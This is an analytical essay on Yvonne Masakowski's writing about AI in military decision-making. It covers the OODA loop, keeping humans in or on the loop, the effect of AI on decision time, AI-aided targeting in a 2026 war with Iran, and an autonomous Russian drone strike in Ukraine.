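# Yvonne Masakowski on AI in military decision-making and human-machine teaming

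## Masakowski's work and the ideas it builds on

Yvonne R. Masakowski is a psychologist and human-factors researcher who writes about how artificial intelligence affects military command, the work of deciding what a force will do and answering for the result. Human factors is the study of how people perform with their equipment and how to design it so that they perform better. Her 27-year career with the US Navy ended at the US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, where officers study strategy and leadership. She set out her views on AI mainly in a 2020 book chapter and in a 2023 NATO report that she co-edited.

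Masakowski (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that AI can sort and analyse vast amounts of data, which shortens the time that commanders and their opponents have to decide. But software does not yet understand context, such as how a foreign culture or a chain of command changes the meaning of an event, so people have to supply the context and make the judgment. Person and machine therefore depend on each other and must work as a team. Somebody has to lead that team, which is why Masakowski ties the subject to the education of officers. More broadly, she claims that the country that leads in AI will dominate the others, that China and Russia already act on that belief, and that the NATO allies can keep pace only if they invest at once and share information that they now keep to themselves.

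Masakowski's career explains much of why she looks at AI from the operator's point of view. She took a first degree in experimental psychology at Rutgers University, a master's in psycholinguistics (the study of how the mind handles language) at the University of Connecticut, and a doctorate in psychology at the City University of New York. She then worked on human factors for the Navy, and was for a time associate director for human factors at the London office of the Office of Naval Research Global, which connects the Navy with scientists abroad. She was also science adviser to the Strategic Studies Group, which developed new concepts of warfare for the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's most senior officer.

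Her interest in leaders comes from her teaching. At the War College she taught leadership and ethics and mentored student theses on AI, work she continued as a research fellow after retiring, according to the Naval War College Foundation's notice of its *Newport Lecture Series with Dr. Yvonne Masakowski* (2022). She was also the US chair of a NATO research task group on developing leaders for multinational operations (HFM RTG 286, under the Human Factors and Medicine panel). Neither the foundation's biography nor the one in the 2020 book lists any work on building AI systems, which is relevant to how much weight to give her predictions about the technology.

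### The texts and who wrote them

The 2020 book has eleven chapters by fifteen authors. Masakowski edited it and wrote the preface and the 34-page first chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future Global Security Environment*. Other people wrote the remaining ten chapters, including Timothy Demy, a military ethicist, on the just war tradition and Imre Porkoláb of the Hungarian Defence Forces on NATO strategy. Anyone who cites the whole book under Masakowski's name can easily attribute another author's conclusion to Masakowski. For example, William Casebeer, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, concludes in chapter 5 that engineers have a moral duty to build an artificial conscience, a system able to reason about moral questions, while Masakowski only asks in the preface whether one is needed.

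Masakowski recalls in the preface that the book grew out of hours of discussion with students and colleagues. Her chapter reads like such a discussion, broad and urgent, moving quickly from smartphones to satellites. Some of its statements can be checked. For instance, China's stated aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 is in a plan that its State Council issued in 2017. Others are forecasts, most importantly the claim that dominance in AI will bring a nation geopolitical and economic dominance. Masakowski bases these forecasts on historical comparisons (the longbow, the tank, radar, the aircraft carrier) and on the views of other forecasters, including the futurist James Canton, who also wrote the book's epilogue. Sometimes she extrapolates herself, as when she argues that an enemy could turn the network that runs a "digital city" into a command grid for war.

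Not all of the historical comparisons support Masakowski's argument. Rivals copied the tank and radar, and the advantage of having them first did not last. She partly concedes this when she writes that nobody has yet challenged today's networks of sensors and unmanned vehicles with similar equipment, and adds, "That day will come." In her view, AI has also been "overpromised and underdelivered" to some extent. She says an organisation has to understand its problem first, because "you can't buy a pound of AI" and plaster it into a crack in the wall. That is sensible advice, but it fits poorly with the claim that AI is the key to global dominance. The chapter came out in July 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, and Masakowski mostly uses "AI" to mean networks of sensors, software that finds patterns in their data, and unmanned vehicles.

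The second text, *Mitigating and Responding to Cognitive Warfare* (Masakowski and Blatny, 2023), presents the findings of a NATO exploratory team, a group that scopes a subject before the alliance commits to longer research. Masakowski edited it with a Norwegian co-editor, Janet Blatny. Cognitive warfare means attempts to change how an opponent perceives, reasons and decides. Masakowski had touched on the subject in 2020, when she opened her preface with Sun Tzu's remark that all warfare rests on deception and warned in her chapter that AI networks make it easier to manipulate information. Cognitive warfare also complicates her case for faster decisions, since a commander gains nothing by deciding quickly on the basis of a planted falsehood. As with the book, the editors did not write everything in the report. Korteling, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, wrote Chapter 10, on education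 and training. Although the subject is close to Masakowski's own work, it would be a mistake to quote the chapter as her view of how to train officers.

Between the two publications, Masakowski gave an online lecture, "Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Warfare", which the War College's foundation hosted on 23 February 2022. A description that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted as *Newport Lecture Series* (2023) presents it as a warning about psychological warfare and as one of the most popular lectures in the series. This account of her argument is based on her written work, which states it more fully.

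The book also received a review by Thomas Culora (2021) in the *Naval War College Review*, titled *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*. The journal's citation lists Masakowski beside Culora as the book's editor. Since the college that publishes the journal also employed Masakowski, the review suggests that the book found readers there but is little evidence of its standing elsewhere.

### The decision cycle and situational awareness

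Masakowski writes that AI networks "accelerate the decision cycle", the repeated sequence of gathering information, acting on it and seeing the result. The best-known model of this cycle is the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, developed in briefings from the 1970s onward.

Suppose a warship's radar picks up an unidentified aircraft sixty nautical miles away, flying straight at the ship at 450 knots. At seven and a half miles a minute, it will be overhead in eight minutes. If the captain would have to fire before it came within twenty miles, the crew has a little over five minutes to identify it.

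The crew first observes. Radar gives the aircraft's course, speed and height. The ship sends the electronic query that friendly military aircraft answer automatically, and gets no answer. Then the crew orients, which means working out what these facts mean. An airliner with a faulty transponder would look the same on the screen as an attacker with its transponder switched off. To tell them apart, the officers draw on the airline timetable, the position of the nearest air corridor, that morning's intelligence report and whatever they know about how pilots in the region usually behave. Next the captain decides among the options, such as warning the aircraft by radio, sending a fighter to look at it, preparing to fire or waiting. If the captain chooses the radio, the operator acts by sending the warning, and the aircraft then turns away or keeps coming. Either way the crew has something new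 to observe, and the loop begins again. The crew might go through it three or four times before the five minutes are up.

Boyd gave most weight to the second step, orientation. In his later diagrams, culture and past experience shape how people orient themselves, which in turn affects what they look for next. Popular versions tend to leave this out and keep only the advice to go through the loop faster than the enemy. If the ship's crew has misidentified the airliner, going through the loop faster leads them to shoot it down sooner.

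Masakowski's division of labour roughly matches the loop. Machines gather and sort, which is mostly observing, and people supply the context, which is mostly orienting. But she does not keep to this division throughout the chapter. She also expects future AI systems to forecast events and to detect an adversary's intent, which is exactly what the captain is trying to work out during those five minutes. It therefore remains open how much of the orienting she would leave to people in the long run. She writes that AI systems have "yet" to master context, which allows for people's share to shrink.

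As the crew observes and orients, it is trying to gain situational awareness, which means knowing what is happening around you, what it means and what is likely to happen next. These three parts follow a definition by the human-factors engineer Mica Endsley, and a crew can have one without the others. The officers may know that an aircraft is descending towards them but not that it is an airliner. Or they may know that it is an airliner but fail to foresee that it will turn at the next point on its route and pass well clear of the ship.

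Masakowski uses the term more broadly than Endsley, applying it to a network or an alliance rather than a person. She writes that networks of sensors, from the sea floor to satellites, have expanded "our" situational awareness, and that allied nations should pool data to maintain a "global situation awareness". The difference matters in practice because more sensors give the ship more data about the aircraft, but an officer already watching forty other contacts may understand the aircraft no better, or even less well.

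### In, on and out of the loop

If the same ship had an AI system that could identify aircraft and launch missiles, the captain, or an officer acting for the captain, might have one of three roles.

With a human in the loop, the system cannot take the action until a person approves it. It may label the aircraft hostile and recommend a missile, but it cannot launch the missile until the officer gives permission. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. It would launch once the aircraft crossed the twenty-mile line, unless the officer had cancelled the engagement. With a human out of the loop, the system selects and carries out the action, and no person can step in. The officer might learn of the launch only after it happened.

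The first two differ in what happens if the officer does nothing, perhaps because a second contact has taken up all the attention in the room. With the officer in the loop, the ship does not fire, and it may be lost if the aircraft is an attacker. With the officer on the loop, the ship fires, and if the aircraft is an airliner, the passengers die. In the preface, Masakowski mentions the two together as a reason to "rest assured", for the moment, that AI systems will not endanger people, although they protect against different mistakes.

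The labels also apply to individual actions, and one system can combine them. The same software might track every aircraft in range without approval, switch on a jammer while an officer supervises, and wait for permission before it fires. Saying that a warship "has a human in the loop" therefore explains very little unless the speaker specifies which action the human has to approve.

### The human-machine team

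A human-machine team consists of people and AI systems that share a task, each doing part of the sensing, judging or acting. On the ship, the software might track all forty contacts and flag the one that has changed course, a turn the officer would have missed. The officer remembers that a neighbouring country's air force is holding an exercise that week, which the software has no record of, and that its pilots often ignore the radio. For this to work, the officer has to know what the flag is based on and be able to give the software information it lacks. An ordinary radar set is less demanding to use because it only displays contacts, and the crew does all the judging.

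Masakowski lists several ways to bring AI into an organisation: as part of a network, as part of the organisation itself, or merely to augment a human decision-maker's thinking. Only some of these are teams in the full sense, and the contributors to the 2020 volume disagree about how seriously to take the word. Casebeer writes of "autonomous teammates" that will need a conscience if they are to collaborate fully with soldiers. In chapter 7, Pauline Shanks Kaurin and Casey Thomas Hart argue instead that even the most sophisticated AI is an instrument of war, on a continuum with swords and chariots, and cannot be an agent in it. People and AI can share a task, as in the definition above, without anyone settling this dispute, but it does affect who is responsible for the missile, since an instrument cannot share the blame.

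Masakowski's students at the War College asked whether they would face a court martial if they ignored an AI system's recommendation, and whether they would face one if they followed it and it turned out to be wrong. Masakowski reports this as one of their main questions and leaves it to policymakers to answer.

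## How AI shortens the time for command decisions

In Masakowski's 2020 chapter, sensors in the air, on land, at sea, under water and in orbit feed a single grid. AI networks combine and analyse the data, forecast what the opponent intends and recommend a response, so the commander can decide sooner. The recommendation is the step that worried her students. How much time the commander gains depends on how much each step saves, and some steps are much better established than others.

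### From sensor to decision

Collecting data is the "observe" step of the OODA loop. Extra sensors save time only if they detect something earlier or if their data reaches the commander without anyone having to phone for it. For example, a listening device on the sea floor saves time when it detects a submarine before any ship could.

Combining and analysing the data moves staff from observing to orienting. Staff officers used to do much of this by hand, comparing reports from systems that could not exchange data. NATO now has software for this work, the Maven Smart System, which it bought in six months. In its 2026 journal, the Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), a NATO-accredited body in Germany, described how the system brought separate data sources onto one platform during the exercise Steadfast Duel.

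Forecasting intent, as the captain must with the unidentified aircraft, is orienting in the full sense. Masakowski expects it only of future systems. Elsewhere she asks for something much easier, systems that detect an adversary's behaviour even if they cannot anticipate intent. Software can report that missile launchers have left their garages, but the movement looks the same whether the crews are going on exercise or preparing to fire.

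The recommendation begins the "decide" step. The US military used AI for this in the US-Israeli war against Iran from 28 February to 8 April 2026. According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), AI tools synthesised intelligence, helped to prioritise targets and built strike packages, the groups of aircraft and weapons used together in an attack. Most of Masakowski's chain is therefore in use, six years after she described it. The exception is forecasting intent, which in her account the commander needs in order to act before the opponent does.

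### The 22 minutes of 11 September 2001

Masakowski writes that it took "approximately 22 minutes" to rally a military response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that commanders have less time today. She gives no source for the figure, but the 9/11 Commission's timeline of the attacks includes two intervals close to it. At 8:24 an air traffic controller in Boston heard a hijacker's voice from American Airlines Flight 11, and at 8:46 two fighters in Massachusetts received the order to take off. At 9:03 the military learned of a second hijacked airliner, and at 9:25 the same two fighters began to patrol over Manhattan.

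Measuring between other points gives very different results. The fighters were in the air 15 minutes after the first call to the military, but an hour passed between the hijacker's first transmission and the patrol over the city. Twenty-two minutes is a poor measure of the whole response, though it is fair for one part of the morning.

The timeline is more useful for finding out where the time went. Thirteen minutes passed between the controller's discovery and the first call that reached the air defence sector. Under the official procedure, a request for fighters went up through the headquarters of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to the Pentagon, then back down the military chain of command. Controllers in Boston ignored this procedure and called the military themselves. They also tried a base in Atlantic City that no longer kept fighters on alert. The general in charge bypassed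 procedure too, telling his subordinate to launch and "get authorities later". But the hijackers had switched off the aircraft's transponder, and the officer directing the fighters did not know where to send them ("I need a direction, a destination"). Flight 11 hit the North Tower at 8:46, before the fighters took off. Once airborne, they went to wait off Long Island.

Better software could have saved some of this time. After hijackers took a third airliner, American 77, FAA radar kept tracking it, but it was missing from controllers' screens for more than eight minutes, partly because of how the software processed the radar returns. By the time it reappeared, controllers either believed it had crashed or were searching to the west while it flew east. Masakowski has in mind the kind of network that would combine all the radar data and flag an airliner turning around without a transponder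 signal.

Quicker data would not have solved the rest of the problem. The procedures assumed a traditional hijacking and had the fighters follow five miles behind the airliner to watch it. Only the president or the secretary of defence could order them to shoot one down. With quicker data, the pilots would have sooner reached a situation for which nobody had given them orders. In Boyd's terms, this was a failure to orient. The people who saved the most time that morning did so by deciding to skip a procedure.

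### When the opponent has the same tools

Masakowski writes that AI networks have accelerated the decision cycle "for the warfighter and for the adversary", and that each advance in AI and computing power increases the risk to global security. In *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, Daniels (2021) similarly questioned the enthusiasm for outpacing an enemy's decisions, since rivals of similar strength can obtain similar technology.

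As an invented example, suppose a commander has 20 minutes between the first sign of an attack and the last moment at which a response would still help. Collecting data takes 8 minutes, analysing it takes 6 and carrying out the order takes 2, which leaves 4 minutes to decide. If AI cuts collection and analysis to 2 minutes in total, the commander has 16 minutes to decide. Later the opponent also acquires AI and prepares attacks faster, which shrinks the window from 20 minutes to 6 and leaves the commander only 2 minutes to decide.

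| Who has AI | Window (minutes) | Collection and analysis | Execution | Left to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 20 | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| Commander only | 20 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Both sides | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Opponent only | 6 | 14 | 2 | None: 10 minutes too late |

Once both sides have AI, the commander has half as long to think as when neither had it. Giving the system up would be worse, because the response would then come ten minutes too late. Each side therefore has a reason to buy the technology even if both end up with less time than they started with. This is the strongest version of Masakowski's call for urgent investment, but it also explains why the investment may leave nobody safer. Whether AI gives a commander more time or less depends on how the opponent uses its own AI. In this example, the commander is better off than at the start only while the window stays longer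 than 8 minutes.

In this example, AI shortens the time the opponent needs to find a target, choose a weapon and send out orders, but not the missile's flight time. The window therefore shrinks most when the defender's warning comes from watching those preparations. If the warning comes from detecting the missile itself, the defender's AI can save time that the opponent cannot easily take back.

Less time also makes mistakes more likely. Kunertova (2026) concludes in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* that military AI leaves more room for human error and miscalculation rather than creating new kinds of vulnerability. In the example, a commander with two minutes has time to do little more than accept or reject the recommendation.

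### The case against speed

Military thinkers have long linked advantage with going through the OODA loop "more skillfully and rapidly" than an adversary, as Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) put it in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1*. Skill and speed can conflict, though, and James Johnson, a scholar of military technology, is more concerned with skill. Drawing on Boyd's emphasis on orientation, Johnson (2022) argues in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* that AI cannot reliably do that part of a commander's work. A force that automates the loop for speed therefore risks accelerating every step except orientation, the most important one.

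Johnson's objection to machines doing the orienting starts from how they learn. Machine learning finds patterns in past data and applies them to new cases. That works well for satellite navigation or logistics, where the information is good and the judgments fairly predictable. War is different because the enemy reacts and small events can have disproportionate effects. Predictions also get worse where data are sparse, as they are for nuclear war, or where somebody has tampered with them. Johnson draws too on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied industrial accidents and argued that in a complex, tightly connected system, a fault spreads before anyone can work out what has gone wrong. For this reason Johnson doubts that armed forces can keep AI safely confined to small tactical decisions. A quick local action can start a crisis that no one at the top intended, and he concludes that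 the spread of AI makes human judgment more important at every level.

Johnson's argument is theoretical and includes no measurements of how commanders perform with and without AI. It also dates from July 2022, four months before ChatGPT, and its unqualified claim that machines cannot do certain things is now less convincing than its point about data. However capable a model is, it has few real nuclear crises to learn from. Generals also have few to learn from, though, and Johnson claims only that human judgment gives them "a sporting chance".

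*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which officers planned with a language model. In one, on 18 July, students on a course for army headquarters staff played a wargame set in the Pacific. One team had Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. Because of earlier experiments, the organisers discouraged the team from using it at the start. As soon as they allowed it, the players asked Donovan for a plan. It gave them one that looked sound but ignored the limits on their resources, and they built on it for half an hour before they noticed. Even then one player defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Donovan had saved the players time on analysis, but they lost that time working on the wrong plan. According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team nearly lost the game because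 of the delay.

In the 1 July exercise, which was about originality, Army strategists in training had to propose a US policy after a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was much less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, but neither the students nor Donovan brought up Taiwan, which the lead facilitator thought relevant although the scenario did not mention it. Wilcox and Metcalf take the omission as a sign that generative AI cannot reason about situations without precedent. That is too much to conclude from one missed topic, particularly as the students missed it too.

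Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential". They don't report the number of players or any scores, or compare how long teams took with and without AI. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and has since released much stronger models, which might well have spotted the resource limits. The more durable finding is that the officers trusted an answer that came quickly and looked complete. A better model could strengthen that habit, since its mistakes would be rarer and harder to see.

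The war against Iran tested AI-aided speed on a far larger scale. The defence analyst John Arquilla considers it a failure. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, an essay for the magazine *Noema*, Arquilla (2026) writes that the United States hit around 500 targets a day in the opening weeks, which he calculates left just under three minutes to consider each one. The US Air Force's goal, by his account, is 1,000 targets an hour, or less than four seconds each. These figures come from dividing the time available by the number of targets, so they measure the pace of the whole organisation, not how long anyone spent on a decision. Twenty officers working in parallel on different targets would have had nearly an hour for each of the 500.

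Arquilla's main example is the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school on the first day of the war, which he says killed 150 people, 120 of them children. The school was next to a Revolutionary Guard facility. In his account, the AI system relied on data from before the school opened a decade ago, and people approved the strike, but nobody checked recent satellite images. He blames the Air Force's obsession with tempo. That is plausible, but outdated information caused such disasters before AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA had relied on old maps.

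Noah Sylvia, an AI specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told The National, for *AI at war in Iran* (2026), that commanders were "facing a greater pressure to create targets more quickly". If so, a faster tempo might do harm by leaving commanders no extra time for each decision, despite the time AI saves. In the invented example, a headquarters that used its 16 minutes to handle four targets, one after another, would be back to 4 minutes for each, even if the opponent changed nothing.

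The fast pace did not settle the war either. Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026) counts more than 13,000 American strikes in 39 days, during which Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. Iran's government was still in power in June. Arquilla sees this as confirmation that bombing an enemy's homeland rarely wins a war by itself, as it failed to do in Korea and Vietnam. If he is right, slower bombing would also have failed, so the outcome is not good evidence that speed did harm. It does, however, count against Masakowski's larger claim that superiority in AI brings dominance.

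Decision advantage is also hard to judge from the war because Iran did not try to compete. On the Council on Foreign Relations panel *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*, one speaker called the pace of the strikes "unmatched" and a demonstration of what AI systems can do for a major military. Another panellist, Jack Shanahan, said Iran had decided from the beginning to cede the conventional fight because it knew it would lose. An opponent that plans to absorb the strikes and keep firing drones has little need to decide faster than the Americans.

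### The case for speed

Commanders often cannot choose the pace, and this is the best reply to these critics. In *The JAPCC AI Handbook*, a March 2026 white paper, Chochtoulas, Nayyar and colleagues (2026) argue that modern operations have become too fast, too large and too complex for people to manage with manual methods alone. They want AI to support human judgment without replacing it, and they warn that AI can fail unpredictably in conditions unlike those in its training data. The handbook is not NATO policy, and one of its four authors works for Airbus, which sells military equipment. Its claims about the limits of human staffs rest more on assertion than on measurement, but in missile defence simple arithmetic is enough to show those limits.

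An anti-ship missile flying just above the waves at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, is hidden from a ship's radar by the curve of the earth until it is about 30 kilometres away. The crew then has 100 seconds to detect, identify and shoot it down. At three times that speed, they would have a little over half a minute. A staff that needed even two minutes to compare reports would be too late in both cases. The countries that Iran attacked faced an average of more than 160 missiles and drones a day between them, and a faster decision cycle was plainly useful for their air defences.

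Arquilla accepts much of this. He favours automated defence of fleets against drone swarms and of computer networks against hackers, and he describes a 2019 wargame at Fort Benning, Georgia, in which a small force that used AI for reconnaissance defeated a much larger attacker that relied on people. By Johnson's own test, automation also suits missile defence, since a crew facing an incoming missile usually has clear information and few choices. Speed matters most when the defender already knows what is coming and will be hit if they wait. It matters less for a list of buildings to bomb, because most of them will still be there in an hour, which leaves time for someone to check a new satellite picture.

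## Keeping people in or on the loop

Masakowski's case for keeping a person in the loop takes up little more than a sentence of her 2020 chapter. After praising AI for speeding up the decision cycle, Masakowski adds that it is "essential to keep the human-in-the-loop", because people "alone have the ability to understand context". Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Good decisions in war depend on context, such as an opponent's culture or who answers to whom in an organisation.
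2. People understand context, and AI has yet to master it.
3. Therefore a person must stay in the loop.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because the premises show only that human understanding has to enter the decision somewhere, not that it has to enter through approval just before the system acts. It could enter much earlier, when a commander plans the operation or writes the rules for opening fire. To conclude that a human must approve the action, Masakowski also has to assume that the person approving it has the time and information to use that understanding. For example, a captain who knows the region well cannot use that knowledge with only two seconds to approve a launch.

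### What AI still misses

Since 2020, the claim that AI has yet to master context has become outdated in some respects but not others, partly because "context" can mean two things. If it means general knowledge of cultures and hierarchies, today's language models have a great deal of it, probably more than most officers have about most countries. They can describe how Iran's Revolutionary Guard relates to the country's regular army, or why a junior officer in some staffs would never contradict a general.

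Context can also mean the particular facts of a case, such as the air force exercise that the warship's officer knew about but the software had no information on. A more capable model would not have helped unless somebody had given it that information. People have this advantage as long as they read messages and hear conversations that never reach the machine, but they can miss things too. In the US Army War College's planning exercises, the language model did not account for limited resources, which looks like a failure to grasp context, but the officers and the model both overlooked Taiwan.

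*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, a 2025 paper, lists poor reliability in unfamiliar environments among the risks of weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions. This version of Masakowski's premise has held up best, since an enemy will try to create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. It also applies most clearly to the kind of AI she had in mind, software that finds patterns in sensor data. A program that recognises fuel tanks in a camera image has no information about culture, even though a language model may have a lot.

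Any argument based on what AI cannot yet do gets weaker as AI improves. Masakowski allows for this in the preface, where her reassurance about people in and on the loop holds only "for the moment". She is responding to the fear that AI might become self-aware and threaten humanity, so her reassurance hardly applies to the likelier danger that a machine will mistake an airliner for a bomber. It also depends on armed forces choosing to keep people in those roles.

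### A forecast beside a recommendation

In chapter 7 of the 2023 NATO report, Masakowski and Eskil Grendahl Sivertsen foresee machines as partners that make independent decisions and will "at times, eliminate" the human in or on the loop.

The 2020 sentence is a recommendation and the 2023 one is a forecast, so they don't necessarily show a change of mind. A doctor can tell a patient that it is essential to stop smoking and still expect the patient to continue. Part of the basis for the forecast is already in the preface to the 2020 book, where Masakowski warns that adversaries will imagine a world without ethical boundaries and will not accept such limits on themselves. If an opponent removes the human to save time, everyone else has less time to respond and is under pressure to do the same.

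Another possibility is that she applied the same argument to a later stage of the technology. If people have to stay in the loop only because AI has not yet mastered context, they can leave it once AI has. On this reading, the 2023 forecast follows from the 2020 argument.

The texts do not show which of these is right, and the phrase may be Sivertsen's, since the 2023 chapter has two authors. But by 2023 Masakowski had put her name to the expectation that the safeguard in her preface would sometimes be missing. Citing her as a defender of the human in the loop without giving the date would be misleading.

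### Who answers for the decision

If an AI system became better than any officer at telling airliners from attackers, the context argument for asking the captain would no longer apply. But if the system did shoot down an airliner, the relatives and the courts would still want a person to answer for it. A commander who delegates a task remains responsible for the result, however good the subordinate or machine. Arguments from responsibility therefore do not weaken as AI improves, or at least not for the same reason. They also bear on the court-martial questions that Masakowski's students asked.

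Two chapters by other contributors to the 2020 book take opposite approaches to this problem. Shanks Kaurin and Hart give two separate arguments for treating AI as an instrument of war. First, they set out what a moral agent in war needs and find that present AI falls short, with strong reason to think this will not change soon. Like Masakowski's, this claim is about the technology of 2020 and will age. Second, they argue that AI lies on a continuum with swords and chariots. This argument is meant to be more durable, but a continuum is not enough to show that AI should be treated as an instrument, since the law treats children and adults very differently even though one becomes the other gradually.

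Casebeer would rather give the machine an artificial conscience. A weapon with a working conscience could refuse an unlawful strike in milliseconds, without waiting for an officer to notice the problem. This would make the person at the last step less necessary, whereas Shanks Kaurin and Hart leave the moral burden on people however capable the weapon becomes.

In practice, the two proposals could coexist. Engineers could build restraint into a weapon and still hold only its users responsible, just as no one blames a rifle's safety catch for a shooting. The disagreement would become clear if the weapon refused an order. Casebeer could call the refusal a moral judgment, while Shanks Kaurin and Hart would presumably call it a design feature or a fault.

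In chapter 8 of the same book, John Shook, Tibor Solymosi and James Giordano raise a harder problem for anyone who relies on responsibility. They expect the law to trace harm back to whoever built or operated the system, but they point out that this link can fail when a system develops traits of its own. An officer might then be formally responsible for something nobody could have foreseen. Punishing that officer would give people someone to blame without making the next mistake less likely. Holding someone responsible helps only if that person understands the system well enough to predict roughly what it will do.

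Responsibility also does not require approval of every shot. The US Senate Armed Services Committee separated the two in a defence bill approved on 10 June 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the bill stresses human judgment and ultimate human responsibility but largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons, and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Under such rules, a commander could remain fully answerable for a weapon that no one supervises.

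### Approval at machine speed

Where the rules require approval, its value depends on how the reviewers work. In an invented example, a targeting system proposes 500 targets a day, about the American pace early in the war against Iran, and 10 of them are mistakes. Officers who spend ten minutes on each target, with recent pictures to compare, catch 8 of the mistakes, while officers who spend one minute catch only 1.

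| Time per target | Review time per day | Officers needed (8-hour shifts) | Mistakes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 83 hours | 11 | 2 |
| 1 minute | 8 hours 20 minutes | 2 | 9 |

Both headquarters have a human in the loop, but the one with nine more officers wrongly bombs seven fewer buildings a day. At 1,000 targets an hour, the goal that Arquilla attributes to the US Air Force, ten-minute reviews would keep about 167 officers busy at any one time. A large military could supply them, although this would use up some of the labour that AI was supposed to save. Careful approval is therefore possible at a high volume of targets, but it takes many officers. Adding staff stops helping only when a single decision has to come within seconds, as in missile defence.

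Reviewers also need evidence from outside the system. If Arquilla's account of the Iranian school strike is right, giving reviewers ten more minutes with the same outdated file would not have changed the outcome.

Witnesses at a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 raised similar concerns, warning that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. This was apparently the hearing that the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that cannot pass laws, announced as *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The hearing's five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts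 Boston. None represented the armed forces or a company that makes targeting software, so the hearing is better evidence of what critics fear than of how human reviewers work.

The critics worry partly about psychology. An article on civilian protection in Just Security warns that people nominally in control may defer to a recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it (automation bias). Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, contrasts the reassuring label "human in the loop" with the habit of letting a tool do part of one's thinking. Judging how serious the problem is in targeting would require figures that only the military can supply, such as how many minutes reviewers spend on each target and how often they reject one. Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, set out what lawmakers should ask defence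 officials about AI targeting and the protections for civilians.

A bipartisan House bill from July 2026 would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, Axios reported in *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Had this rule applied to the school, somebody would have had to look beyond the system's own data, though another outdated record might still have satisfied the rule. The bill's other main requirement is looser. Lethal uses would need "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", and because of the "or", an officer who merely watches could be enough.

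The verification rule would lapse after five years, which suggests that its sponsors, like Masakowski in 2020, see the human check as a remedy for the current state of the technology. The bill also exempts missile defence, where information from a second source would often come too late.

### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two other people. In the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reconstructed the attack from interviews with Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the team that examined the wreckage.

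According to these sources, Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station. It navigated by comparing its camera footage with stored images of the terrain. Near the station, its software was to pick the exact target, most likely propane tanks, which it had learned to recognise from training images. Investigators found an Nvidia minicomputer on board such drones but no antennas, so nobody could redirect a drone or call it off after launch. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

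The drone's operators chose the petrol station before launch and gave up control when they launched it. The headlines of Kramer's report and of Ruberry (2026), *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, make the machine's share of the decision sound larger than it was. In this report's terms, the human was out of the loop for the final choice of target and the strike, but people had decided to attack a civilian site.

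It is therefore uncertain whether a human pilot would have saved the three victims. A pilot with a video link might have seen people running and turned away, or might have flown on, since Russian forces were deliberately targeting petrol stations. Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed one of its Jetson Orin modules, but the account of what the software did comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, whose country is a party to the war.

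Even so, the case shows that armed forces have reasons other than speed for taking people out of the loop. Enemies can jam a drone's radio link, and drone pilots in Ukraine have become prime targets themselves. A weapon without a link avoids both problems. Russia seems to have drawn this conclusion more than once. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes another model, the V2U, which also lacks the parts an operator would need to control it and selects its own targets. Ukraine has also tested systems that select their own targets.

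Some experts see a humanitarian case for such weapons, according to Kramer. An artillery shell has no means of detecting bystanders, whereas a weapon with a camera could in principle abort a strike. Such a weapon would be an improvement over the shell if someone trained it to recognise bystanders as well as propane tanks, but not obviously an improvement over a drone with an attentive pilot.

### Control without approving every shot

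For more than a decade, campaigners and researchers have looked for a standard that requires more than a click of approval but does not require a person to pull every trigger. It is usually called meaningful human control, a term the British organisation Article 36 introduced to the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. Military researchers have since taken up the idea. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Cognitive Warfare*, a paper for a NATO symposium, Kosack and Krüger link the calls for such control to the risks of integrating AI, and a NATO study addressed the subject in 2026.

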